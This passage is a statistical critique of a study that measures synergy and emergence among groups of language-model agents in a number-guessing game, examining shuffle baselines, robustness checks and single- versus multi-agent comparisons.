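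| Emergence capacity (p) | 0.252 / 0.020 / 0.061 | 0.110 / 0.012 / 0.200 | 0.006 / 0.193 / 0.003 | all below 10⁻⁹ |
| Practical criterion (p) | 0.011 / 0.233 / 0.068 | 0.002 / 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.215 / 0.00003 / 0.000005 | 0.052 / 0.010 / 0.0002 |
| Differentiated groups (%) | 86 / 92 / 80 | 68 / 77 / 86 | 64 / 77 / 86 | 89 / 94 / 97 |

Emergence capacity was significant in seven of the twelve combinations of model and condition, and the practical criterion was significant in eight. Riedl concludes that the capacity for synergy is robust across the more capable models, with stronger evidence for it under personas or theory-of-mind prompting than under the plain prompt.

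The pattern across conditions varied by model, however. With GPT-4.1, evidence from the practical criterion was strongest in the plain condition and weakest in the theory-of-mind condition. With Gemini and Qwen3, the order was reversed. Gemini passed the emergence capacity test in the plain condition but not in the persona condition.

The main triplet result has not clearly been replicated either. Riedl gives only one combined p-value for $I_3$ and one for $G_3$ for each of these models, so we can't tell whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised $I_3$. $G_3$ was significant for Llama 70B, Gemini and Qwen3, but not for the GPT-4.1 groups with personas. Qwen3 had a significant $G_3$ but no significant $I_3$, the opposite of the GPT-4.1 result under the theory-of-mind prompt.

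Llama 8B mostly failed the game. Its groups guessed too high, then overcompensated and guessed too low. Riedl says they could not break this cycle by establishing specialised roles, but by the study's own test, 80 to 92 per cent of the groups had differentiated agents. In two of the three conditions, that share was at least as high as for Llama 70B. The test detects agents that differ consistently, whether or not their differences help the group reach the target.

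### Qwen3's reasoning loops

Qwen3, which Riedl describes as a reasoning model, often got stuck before answering, generating long chains of reasoning that kept returning to the same point, even at a temperature of 1. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and describes three forms of it.

In some loops, an agent that had received "too low" for 8 and "too high" for 9 concluded that the feedback was contradictory and reread the instructions. It did not recognise that the other agents' guesses could have changed between those rounds. In other loops, the agent went back and forth between choosing the midpoint and adjusting to the group. A third kind of loop came from trying to model the other agents. Some agents noted that the others might have changed their guesses but that they could not know. Some tried assigning specific numbers to those guesses, and some treated them as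 constant to make the problem manageable.

Riedl reduced the looping by adding a line to Qwen3's prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. This makes Qwen3's results hard to compare with the others, because repeating guesses makes each agent more predictable from its own past, which $I_{\min}$ can count as synergy. The shuffling only partly removes this effect, because it breaks up runs of repeated guesses that last more than two rounds. Qwen3 also had by far the strongest evidence of emergence capacity. Running another model with the same extra line would show how much of that evidence comes from the instruction.

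### The same game with people

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared language models with people in the same game. They did not use information decomposition, but their results show what differentiated roles can look like. They matched 18 earlier sessions played by human groups of 2 to 17, and tested versions of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In some games, players learned only the direction of the group's error, as in Riedl's experiment. In others, they also learned its size.

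When groups of two or three learned only the direction of their error, the groups of models needed fewer rounds on average than the human groups in every model condition. But people benefited much more from learning the size of the error, and they improved more reliably from one game to the next.

People also changed their guesses less often. When a human group's sum was 10 too high, it typically fell by about 8 in the next round, whereas the models' sum fell by about 14 and overshot the target. In games where players were told the size of the error, 19 per cent of people in the largest groups kept the same guess for the whole game, leaving fewer players to adjust. No model player did this in any condition.

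This human strategy would score low on Riedl's measures. As with trained agents in fixed roles, any pair that includes an agent that never changes its guess has zero emergence capacity. If two members of a group of ten never change their guesses, 17 of the 45 pairs score zero, however much those two help the others. Applying the decomposition to human games would show whether people who coordinate well have more or less measured synergy than language models.

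### Groups that interact directly

Riedl's agents affect one another only through the group feedback. In most practical multi-agent systems, agents exchange messages, debate or divide up a job, and no published study seems to have tested for synergy among agents in such a group. Recent studies of agent groups use related terms or tasks but measure something else.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B play six games, including a version of sum-guessing, and let them see some of one another's past actions. Seeing more tended to help or make no difference in the games where individual incentives broadly matched the group's interest, including sum-guessing. Agents in sum-guessing tended to imitate the peers they observed.

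Imitation can help in Ilami and Heydari's version because the score depends on how close the sum is to the target. If ten agents all guess 8 when the target is 84, they miss by only 4, which scores well in this version but fails in Riedl's, where the sum has to be exact. A group can therefore do well in Ilami and Heydari's version through redundancy alone. Adding observation links to Riedl's version would better test whether direct contact produces complementary guesses or just more copying.

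*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents where 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply. Its "higher-order" interactions are discussions among three or more agents, and its main score measures how equally the members take part. The score can be high without any synergy, for example when three agents take equal turns posting the same sentence. In experiments with 22 language models, the score was nearly the same for every model, which is unsurprising because the experimenters decided which agents interacted.

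*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) presents a method for applying PID to conversations. The method uses a language model to estimate how much more probable a text becomes when the model also sees one or more earlier texts. With two earlier texts as the sources, this information can be divided into unique, redundant and synergistic parts using MMI. Goodall and colleagues tested the decomposition on 325 claims from student essays, each with two supporting premises. The premises carried on average 0.63 bits of redundancy and 0.32 bits of synergy per token of the claim. They mention group deliberation as a possible application, and the same method could treat two agents' arguments as the sources and a third agent's reply as the target.

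For claims with more than two premises, Goodall and colleagues took the information in all the premises together and subtracted the sum of what each carries alone. The average difference was −0.34 bits per token for two premises, −0.87 for three and −1.41 for four, which they interpret as a shift towards redundancy.

But like $\Psi$, this difference can fall as sources are added even if synergy stays the same. If all the premises shared 0.54 bits and had 0.20 bits of synergy regardless of their number, the values would be −0.34, −0.88 and −1.42 for two, three and four premises.

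## Does the finding about language-model groups survive stricter tests?

Riedl's appendix repeats the synergy tests on the number-guessing groups with different bins, estimators, redundancy functions, trend corrections and game lengths. The practical criterion stays higher than in the shuffled data in most of these checks. Emergence capacity is less stable, because the prompts that seem to produce it depend on how trends are removed from the guesses. For either measure, none of the checks clearly rules out the simpler explanation that agents can register synergy just by having some memory of their own.

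### 600 weak results

On the practical criterion, about 3.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups passed individually, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, yet Fisher's combined test was highly significant. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of $k$ separate p-values:

$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i.$$

If no group differs from its shuffled data, $F$ averages $2k$, or 1,200 for 600 groups, with a standard deviation of about 49. A slight tendency shared by all 600 groups can make the combined result significant even when no single group is. For example, if every group had a p-value of 0.25, $F$ would be 1,664 and the combined p-value would be below $10^{-16}$.

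A significant Fisher test is therefore evidence that some groups score higher than their shuffled data, but it doesn't show which ones or how many. If a group's p-value is 0.25, a quarter of its shuffled copies score at least as high as the real game, so that result alone is too weak to call the group emergent.

The comparison with 5 per cent is also slightly unfair, because very short games can't pass the test. A six-round game has three blocks of two rounds, which can be ordered in only six ways. About one shuffle in six therefore reproduces the original game, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.17 if ties count. Riedl raised the number of shuffles from 200 to 1,000, but this doesn't change the limit.

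Ties between real and shuffled values may also explain an odd result for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost the same share of its groups passed (3.3 per cent), but the combined p-value was 1. Most of the model's groups oscillated, and the block shuffle leaves a perfectly regular oscillation unchanged. Every shuffled value then equals the real one, which gives a p-value of 1. The combined p-value may therefore be 1 because the shuffle can't test oscillating groups, rather than because they lack synergy.

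### The 1-bit ceiling

The 1-bit limit on the uncorrected practical criterion follows from its formula, which subtracts only non-negative amounts from $I(V;V')$. With two bins, the entropy of the next error is at most 1 bit, so

$$\Psi\le I(V;V')\le H(V')\le 1\ \text{bit}.$$

At least 3.88 bits of the highest corrected score, 4.88, therefore came from how low the shuffled data scored.

Small samples bias $\Psi$ downward, so some correction is needed. But a positive corrected score means only that a group scored higher than its shuffled data. For example, a group with a $\Psi$ of −3 and a median of −3.5 on its shuffled data has a corrected score of +0.5, even though its macro signal predicts 3 bits less than the sum of its agents' separate predictions.

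The correction can even produce a high score for a group with no synergy. Suppose ten agents always make identical guesses, alternating between two low rounds and two high rounds. After either guess, the next is low half the time and high half the time, so the current guesses don't help predict the next round and $\Psi$ is zero.

The shuffle keeps each block of two rounds together. If the blocks are low-low and high-high, successive guesses in a long shuffled game match about 75 per cent of the time, so each agent's guess carries 0.189 bits of information about the next group error. $\Psi$ includes this amount once for the group and subtracts it ten times, once for each agent, so the shuffled value is −1.70 bits. The corrected score for ten agents that merely copy one another is then +1.70 bits.

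Riedl and Rosas describe the practical criterion as "significantly above zero, confirming dynamical emergence" in these groups, but the corrected scores can't confirm that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. The uncorrected scores would show how many groups meet that condition, and the shuffled scores would then show whether small-sample bias could explain the rest.

### Trends and unequal games

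Agents following binary search all move in the same direction early on, which could look like coordination. Riedl therefore calculated the corrected practical criterion on four versions of the data.

| Data | Median score | Lowest quarter of groups at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Original guesses, relative to an equal share of the target | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Each agent's linear trend removed | 0.073 | −0.041 |
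| Simulated binary search removed | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| Agents' reactivity | 0.111 | −0.015 |

All four medians are significantly above zero, so a steady drift in the guesses can't be the whole explanation. But drift does seem to explain a lot, because removing linear trends lowers the median by about 60 per cent and leaves more than a quarter of the groups below zero.

Riedl simulated a binary search using agents that always guess the midpoint of the remaining range. Subtracting their behaviour removes the large early jumps and the later zigzag, which a straight line can't capture. However, the simulated agents are identical and make no random choices, so the baseline doesn't represent a group whose agents have their own habits but ignore one another.

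To test whether a single threshold created the effect, values were sorted into three bins instead of two. The effect on the practical criterion was still significant in all three conditions, with p-values of 0.00003 for the plain prompt, 0.001 for personas and 0.009 for personas with theory of mind. About 5.8 per cent of groups passed individually, still close to the 5 per cent expected by chance.

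Games also differ in length because they stop when the group wins. A group that goes longer without winning supplies more data and has more time to develop a pattern. Riedl addressed this by using only the first 15 rounds, which excluded about 40 per cent of the data. The combined test remained significant overall ($p=2.7\times10^{-6}$) and in the plain and theory-of-mind conditions, but was marginal in the persona condition ($p=0.059$).

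When the analysis was limited to ten rounds, only the theory-of-mind condition passed (p = 0.028), and its result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three conditions. Ten rounds provide only nine round-to-round transitions, so the test may be too weak to detect a real effect. Still, the evidence for the other two prompts depends on longer games. This restriction also excludes the groups that won quickly, which might have coordinated differently.

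Riedl also tried another macro signal, the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of agents' guesses that varies most over time. When the agents mostly move together, this combination is nearly the same as the total of their guesses, so it is not a very different target from the group error.

### Emergence capacity under other corrections

Which prompt appears to produce synergy depends on the check used, although the emergence-capacity measure initially looks stronger because individual groups pass its test far more often than chance would predict. The percentages below are the shares of groups that pass individually, and the p-values are from tests of whether corrected scores in a condition tend to be above zero.

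| Check on emergence capacity | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins, $I_{\min}$ | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Two bins, MMI | 22% | 26% | 12.4% |
| Two bins, linear trends removed | highly significant | highly significant | p = 0.099 |
| Three bins, linear trends removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| Three bins, simulated binary search removed | not significant | not significant | p = 0.025 |

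(The appendix gives the plain result under MMI as 0.22 per cent, but only 22 per cent fits the overall figure of 20 per cent.)

With three bins, no condition shows synergy under both corrections. Removing linear trends leaves synergy in the plain and persona groups but not in the theory-of-mind groups. Removing the simulated binary search leaves it only in the theory-of-mind groups, and the effect is no longer significant when all the groups are combined (p = 0.948).

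With three bins and linear trends removed, theory-of-mind groups typically had less measured synergy than their own shuffled data. The p-value of 0.991 comes from a one-sided test of whether scores are above zero. Testing whether they are below zero would give a p-value of about 0.009 on the same data.

The reversal may occur because the synergy in the plain and persona groups comes largely from the binary search that their prompts recommend. Correcting the data with a straight line leaves the search's zigzag in place, while the simulated baseline is meant to remove it. This wouldn't explain why the theory-of-mind groups improve under the baseline.

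The three-bin results may also just be noisy. Two agents have 16 possible combinations of present and next states with two bins and 81 with three, but a ten-round game provides only nine observations in either case. Another of Riedl's checks, Jeffreys smoothing, adds half a count to each combination so that none is empty. This prevents some extreme estimates but doesn't make up for the missing data. It adds eight artificial observations to the nine real ones with two bins, and more than 40 with three.

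MMI gives the largest synergy that any non-negative decomposition allows, so it is not a conservative choice for measuring synergy. Riedl presents it as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. Fewer groups passed with MMI, but that check also used a different small-sample correction, and the choice of redundancy function affects the shuffled scores too.

The bigger limitation is that $I_{\min}$ and MMI make the same error about two independent bits that each stay the same. Riedl and Rosas now recommend checking results with a second redundancy function "from a different family, able to disagree with the first." They also recommend testing the method on known examples, including one with only unique information, on which MMI and BROJA give different results. Repeating the guessing-game analysis with BROJA would meet both recommendations.

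### Which shuffles preserve an agent's memory?

An agent has memory here if its present guess helps predict its next one. A test for interaction needs shuffled data that keep this memory but break the connection between agents.

| Shuffle | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange two-round blocks in the same order for all agents | The combination of guesses in each round | Patterns longer than two rounds, including each agent's longer memory |
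| Exchange guesses between agents within each round | The group total in every round | Each agent's identity and memory |
| Shift each agent's series by a different number of rounds | Nearly all of each agent's memory | The alignment between agents |

Riedl's main text describes a time-shift test that would "preserve individual dynamics while disrupting cross-agent alignment", as in the last row. But the detailed description in the appendix matches the first row, where all agents' rounds move together. This keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks up their individual histories, so agents can score higher than the shuffled data through memory alone.

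Two independent agents that each repeat a high or low guess 90 per cent of the time have an emergence capacity of 0.531 bits, like the two persistent bits described earlier. In a long game, shuffling two-round blocks lowers the chance of a repeat to about 70 per cent and the emergence capacity to 0.144 bits. Subtracting the shuffled value leaves 0.39 bits of apparent synergy, even though the agents are not connected.

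The practical criterion has the same problem. With two bins, the ten independent Gaussian signals from the earlier example have a $\Psi$ of 0.16 bits in a long recording and 0.03 bits after the block shuffle. The corrected score is 0.13 bits, higher than the median of 0.073 in the GPT-4.1 groups. An effect of the reported size can therefore arise without coordination. The calculation doesn't prove that memory caused the result, because real guesses may be less predictable than these signals, especially with their trends removed.

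Riedl responds to concerns about memory by reporting that the effects persist after removing linear trends and the simulated binary search. Both corrections help, but an agent can repeat its guesses or alternate between them without those guesses following a linear trend or matching those of the simulated agents.

Riedl also considers whether agents that learn at different speeds could produce apparent synergy without having stable roles. In 32 per cent of groups, agents differed significantly in how their guesses changed over time. One of Riedl's arguments against this explanation is that $G_3$, the gain from a triplet over its best pair, was significant more often in the block-shuffle test than in the test that exchanges guesses between agents. Riedl infers that synergy depends on lasting identities. The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion, because exchanging guesses destroys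 identities. If identities produced the synergy, real groups should beat that shuffle more often than they beat the block shuffle.

Riedl accepts that memory can produce a positive result for Llama 8B. About 10.5 per cent of Llama 8B groups passed the emergence-capacity test, but Riedl calls this emergence "mostly spurious" because it reflects coupling over time rather than complementary behaviour. One reason for treating GPT-4.1 differently comes from triplets of agents, where 20 per cent of its groups had a significant $G_3$, compared with 2.6 per cent for Llama 8B. That difference needs explaining, but $G_3$ can also be positive because the third agent has unique information.

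Shifting each agent's series separately would be a better test but an incomplete one, because all ten agents receive the same feedback, and shifting would break their shared response to it as well as any adjustment to one another. Riedl and Rosas list shared cues and autocorrelation (a series' resemblance to its own past) among the explanations to rule out before attributing synergy to interaction. A suitable baseline would simulate agents that remember their guesses and respond to the group's feedback, each with its own habits and random variation, but never reason about the others. If real groups scored higher than the simulated ones, memory and shared feedback would not be enough to explain the difference.

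### Does thinking about others increase synergy?

In the full GPT-4.1 games, the evidence mostly suggests that theory-of-mind prompting lowers synergy. Riedl and Rosas, however, list it among the ways to increase synergy and claim that it moves groups toward "synergy dominance". Riedl's web page about the study also describes both emergence measures as significantly higher in the theory-of-mind condition.

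Of the 200 groups in each condition, 18 per cent passed the emergence-capacity test in the theory-of-mind condition and 37 per cent in the plain-prompt condition. This difference is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.00002 in an ordinary comparison of proportions). Shorter games don't seem to explain it, because a similar share of groups finished before round ten in both conditions. $G_3$ was near zero with theory of mind, and Riedl found its distribution significantly lower than in the plain-prompt condition (p = 0.036).

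The prompt clearly increased $I_3$, which Riedl and Rosas emphasise in its normalised form, Total Stability. But redundancy alone can raise that measure, so the increase isn't evidence of more synergy. In their own summary, they locate the effect in "agent pairs, not triplets", and a high value for pairs doesn't establish synergy either.

Some checks favour the paper's claim. Theory of mind was the only condition to pass the practical criterion in ten rounds, and the only one to pass the three-bin test of emergence capacity after the simulated binary search was removed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, the evidence on the practical criterion was also stronger with theory of mind than with the plain prompt. Synergy may therefore have increased under some definitions, but these results don't establish that it came to dominate.

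A p-value below 0.05 in one condition and above 0.05 in another is also weak evidence that the conditions differ. Riedl and Rosas recommend using matched null models and dividing synergy by the total information, or by the target's entropy, before comparing conditions. Following that advice here would mean choosing one measure in advance and directly testing whether the theory-of-mind prompt raises this normalized synergy.

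### One game and five models

Riedl acknowledges that synergy is hard to establish even with many robustness tests, that pairwise measures miss higher-order synergy, and that the study uses only one task. The game rewards complementary behaviour unusually directly, and the study doesn't test agents that can exchange messages, hold different information or work on separate parts of a job.

The analysis also extends only one round ahead. Riedl and Rosas advise reporting at least one other timescale, which could matter here because an alternating group looks very different after one round but almost unchanged after two. The main tests use only groups of ten, and comparing sizes would require a separate null model for each size because the practical criterion subtracts one term per agent.

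All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and every group used copies of a single model. Groups that mix models might have more varied habits, which could raise measured synergy even if the agents didn't adapt to one another. Agents using newer models might also recognise that identical strategies fail and choose randomly between two nearby guesses each round. Such a group could often win with no emergence capacity, because no agent's current guess would help predict the next round.

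## Do more synergistic groups perform better?

A group can have synergy that doesn't help it win more often. Even if synergy helps, the group may still do worse than one agent working alone. Riedl's number-guessing study tests whether groups have synergy and whether it helps them succeed, but not whether a group beats a single agent.

The game has no natural single-agent version. One agent that controlled the total could find any target from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by binary search, but it would have no other agents to coordinate with. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that groups can't be compared with a lone agent on tasks that no single agent can attempt. For such tasks, they suggest forming groups at random and rating each member's skill on other tasks.

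### Similar success under three prompts

GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts. With 200 groups per prompt, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. If about half the groups succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two prompts would extend about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate.

The measures of coordination changed much more clearly than performance did. Compared with the plain prompt, theory-of-mind prompting halved the share of groups with significant emergence capacity and made the group's next error more predictable from triplets of agents. Either these two properties matter little for winning, or their effects roughly cancelled out. Groups given the theory-of-mind prompt were not detectably better at the game, although Riedl's web page about the study describes the prompting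 as turning a chaotic crowd into a stable, coordinated collective.

### Winning groups stop early

Comparing groups that received the same prompt would be a more direct test, but game length confounds the comparison. Synergy could correlate with failure only because failing groups play for longer and have more time to develop a pattern.

Riedl dealt with this by measuring synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds, but about 23 per cent of the 600 groups finished before round ten and so had no score. To compensate, Riedl gave extra weight to the remaining groups whose targets were like those of the missing groups. For example, if only half the groups with a certain kind of target last ten rounds, each one that does counts roughly twice.

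The weights depend only on the target's difficulty, which Riedl judged by the target's distance from the midpoint and its remainder when divided by the number of agents. The remainder matters because ten identical guesses can add up to 80 but not 84. The weights correct for some groups having easier targets, but not for some groups coordinating better.

Suppose 100 well-coordinated groups and 100 poorly coordinated groups face equally difficult targets. Sixty of the well-coordinated groups win before round ten, but only ten of the poorly coordinated groups do. Half of the remaining groups in each set win later.

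| | Well coordinated | Poorly coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Win before round ten | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Win later | 20 of 40 | 45 of 90 |
| Win overall | 80% | 55% |

Among the groups that lasted ten rounds, the success rate would be 50 per cent in both sets, so an analysis of only those groups would wrongly suggest that coordination doesn't matter. Reweighting by difficulty wouldn't change this result, because every target is equally difficult. Leaving out the groups that won early could also create a relationship among the remaining groups that doesn't hold for all groups. Riedl's analysis therefore mainly shows which groups succeed among those that don't win quickly.

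### Synergy and redundancy together

Riedl used a regression to predict success from both measures and their product:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_S S+\beta_R R+\beta_{SR}\,S R+\text{controls}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a group succeeds, and $S$ and $R$ are its synergy and redundancy, corrected using shuffled data. The controls are the target's difficulty and the prompt, so differences in average success between prompts can't explain the result.

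Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did ($\beta_{SR}=0.24$, $p=0.014$), meaning that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. Each extra unit of redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by $e^{0.24}=1.27$. Riedl doesn't give the units, so it is hard to tell whether this effect is large.

Riedl concludes that groups perform better when they have both synergy and redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas write that performance improves "only when both are present". A positive interaction between the two isn't enough to establish this, because the corrected scores can be negative and the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose the coefficients for synergy and redundancy alone, $\beta_S$ and $\beta_R$, are zero, the baseline success rate is 50 per cent, and "high" and "low" mean scores of +1 and −1. If the interaction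 is positive, groups low in both have the same predicted success rate as groups high in both, and it is above 50 per cent.

| | Low redundancy | High redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low synergy** | 56% | 44% |
| **High synergy** | 44% | 56% |

In this example, groups that are low on both measures do as well as groups that are high on both. The real pattern may differ, because a coefficient can be nonzero without being statistically significant. Reporting the predicted success rate for each combination would show whether being high on both helps.

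Redundancy in this regression doesn't show that agents are aligned on a goal. Riedl and Rosas interpret it as agents' alignment with the group's error, but the regression used the emergence-capacity version of the measures, in which the target is two agents' joint next state and the group error isn't included.

Riedl calculated synergy and redundancy with MMI, which gives independent agents both if they are predictable from their own past. The groups with both may therefore be those whose members behave steadily. Steadiness could plausibly help in this game, since language models tend to overcorrect, but it doesn't require complementary roles. Riedl's corrections remove only some of this effect of MMI. Repeating the regression with BROJA would show whether the interaction between synergy and redundancy depends on it.

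The interaction also needs replication. Riedl reports that it holds under other estimation methods, but those checks reuse the same groups, so they don't test whether it would appear in new ones. A researcher could also reasonably have chosen a different measure of synergy, number of bins or cutoff round. If there were no real effect, five independent analyses would have about a 7 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower. Riedl's 1,200 games with four other models could provide a first replication, but the paper reports the interaction only for GPT-4.1.

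### Does theory-of-mind prompting work through synergy?

Riedl also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Theory-of-mind prompting raised the probability of success by an estimated 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy (95 per cent confidence interval about 0 to 7 points, $p=0.053$). Riedl calls this result marginal in the main text and significant in the appendix, but it is not significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

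The sign of the estimate is ambiguous too. An indirect effect is roughly the prompt's effect on synergy multiplied by synergy's effect on success, so it is positive if both are positive or both are negative. In the full games, fewer groups had significant emergence capacity under theory-of-mind prompting. If the prompt also lowered synergy in the first ten rounds, a positive indirect effect would suggest that synergy *reduces* success. Riedl doesn't report the two effects separately, so we can't tell which case applies.

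Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both synergy and success. Riedl randomized the prompts, which makes comparisons between prompts fair, but couldn't randomize synergy. A group whose members happened to settle down early might have both more measured synergy and a better chance of winning, even if the synergy contributed nothing.

In a better experiment, each group would play several games with different targets. Researchers could then measure synergy in some games and success in others, and groups that won quickly would still provide data. To test whether synergy causes success, they would also need an intervention that changes synergy without changing anything else that affects success. Theory-of-mind prompting doesn't do this, because it also includes an instruction to reason step by step.

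### Alignment and roles in human groups

Riedl sees the interaction as consistent with research on human teams, which suggests that groups need shared goals as well as different contributions from their members. Among the studies cited, Stasser and Titus (1985) found that groups often fail to pool information that only some members have, and Goldstone and colleagues (2024) found that people playing the number-guessing game developed specialised roles.

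The human research makes it plausible that alignment and complementarity both matter, but it doesn't replicate the interaction between the two PID measures. Riedl and Rosas go further and say that human groups show "the same signature", but a specialised role isn't the same as measured synergy. For example, a person who helps the group by never changing a guess would have zero emergence capacity with every partner.

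Research on teams also uses "synergy" to describe performance. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) explains that a team has strong synergy if it at least matches its best member, and weak synergy if it beats the average member. Human teams can achieve strong synergy when they know who has expertise and can demonstrate that an answer is correct. When they don't know who has expertise, they usually achieve only weak synergy.

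A group can have synergy in both the performance sense and the PID sense without its members interacting. Suppose three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time, more often than any member. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, each answer carries 0.119 bits of information about the correct answer, and any two together carry 0.219 bits. MMI therefore gives the pair 0.100 bits of synergy, as does BROJA. This synergy comes from having a second opinion, and one model answering the same question several times could provide it too.

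### Groups compared with single agents

Generating several answers improves performance even when agents don't communicate, so a fair comparison between a group and a single agent must account for how much computation each uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 model-benchmark combinations.

| Method | Accuracy |
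|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 67.0% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 74.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

Debating lowered the five agents' accuracy as a group by about 3 percentage points compared with a vote on the answers they gave before the debate. Debate still looks useful when compared with a single answer.

In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that multi-agent systems were on average 3.2 percentage points less accurate than a single agent giving one answer. They were 4.2 points less accurate than single agents that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. Multi-agent systems beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but they lost that advantage in 53 of them when the single agent could sample more.

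Two other studies held one resource constant between single agents and groups, and reached similar conclusions. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents consistently matched or beat the groups. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) instead held the number of model calls constant.

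Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this result. By the data processing inequality, processing a piece of information can't increase how much it reveals about something else. Messages between agents can therefore lose information from the original material but can't add any, so a single agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly gains nothing from them. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, so Tran and Kiela expect groups to become more competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly.

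Groups have more to gain when each agent holds different evidence, but they don't always use that evidence. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) cites findings that a team whose members each have part of the evidence can do worse than one agent that has all of it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a small, openly available model on a four-choice task with the evidence divided among the agents, the debating agents did worse than random guessing.

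The task and the strength of the model also matter. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations, using the same tools and matched computation. The multi-agent systems ranged from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70 per cent worse on planning that has to be done in sequence. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent was already more than about 45 per cent accurate. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that, in 15 of 16 validation cases, this rule correctly predicted whether the best multi-agent system would help.

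*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models can outperform much larger single models on tasks that require tools. This finding need not conflict with the other results, because the paper compares models of different sizes. Most of the benefit came from better reasoning by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. Letting the other agents reason helped little or hurt performance, so the advantage may come more from good direction than from the agents' joint contributions.

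None of these comparisons appears to have measured synergy with information decomposition. Kim and colleagues use a predictor called "redundancy", but this isn't necessarily redundancy as defined in partial information decomposition. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the parity of three independent bits as an example of synergistic evidence. Researchers could turn this example into an experiment by giving each of three agents one bit and comparing the team with a single agent that sees all three. They could then repeat the comparison with a task in which every agent has the same bit. With equal budgets, this would show how well a team uses evidence known to be synergistic, and whether any disadvantage relative to the single agent grows when the bits are informative only together.

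## Does measured synergy show emergence or a collective agent?

Even if synergy doesn't make a group better at its task, it might show that the group is more than a collection of parts. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

"Only if" makes synergy necessary for emergence but not sufficient, so finding synergy doesn't establish emergence even if the criterion is right. The XOR of two coin flips has 1 bit of synergy, but few people would call that system an agent. Riedl and Rosas don't always keep to this distinction. When they discuss human–AI pairs, they write that the criterion "requires only Syn > 0", as if any positive amount were enough.

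Whether emergence requires synergy depends on how emergence is defined. Fireflies flashing in unison are a common example of emergence, but if they are perfectly synchronised, each firefly gives as much information about the next flash as the whole swarm does, so there is no synergy. Riedl and Rosas would have to say that the swarm isn't emergent, which is consistent but follows from their definition, not from evidence about fireflies. They call the criterion falsifiable, but data can falsify only the claim that a particular system has synergy about a particular outcome.

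### The theorem behind the criterion

The criterion comes from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which addresses an old puzzle about how a whole could have any influence that its parts lack. The positions of all the birds in a flock determine its shape at any moment, but the shape may still predict something about the future that cannot be predicted from any single bird. The paper calls such a feature causally emergent. With observational data alone, "causal" here means only that the feature helps to predict what happens next.

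Under their main theorem, a system has a causally emergent feature if and only if the present states of its parts have synergy about the system's next state. This is stronger than an "only if" condition, but the target is the system's own future instead of a task outcome. Two coins tossed afresh each round have 1 bit of synergy about whether they match now, but no information about the next toss. If matching is the task, they meet the 2026 condition but not the 2020 one.

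The theorem also allows the complete list of the parts' states to count as a feature, and that list is causally emergent whenever there is synergy. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system has an interesting collective property, such as a shape or a goal.

### Two coins in separate rooms

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and leaves them in separate rooms. Let the macro signal be whether they match. Because neither coin moves, the signal's present value predicts its future value perfectly, giving 1 bit of information. Neither coin alone gives any information about whether they match, so the practical criterion $\Psi$ is $1-0-0=1$ bit, and the match counts as causally emergent.

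It even meets the condition for what Rosas and colleagues call pure causal decoupling, in which a collective property, described by them as having "a life of its own", helps to predict the system's future but not the future of any individual part.

Choosing a different redundancy function doesn't remove this problem, because $\Psi$ doesn't use one. Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive $\Psi$ shows emergence under any decomposition with certain properties. One required property is that synergy about a target can't be smaller than synergy about something computed from that target. The coins have 1 bit of synergy about whether they will match, so they must have at least 1 bit of synergy about their joint next state.

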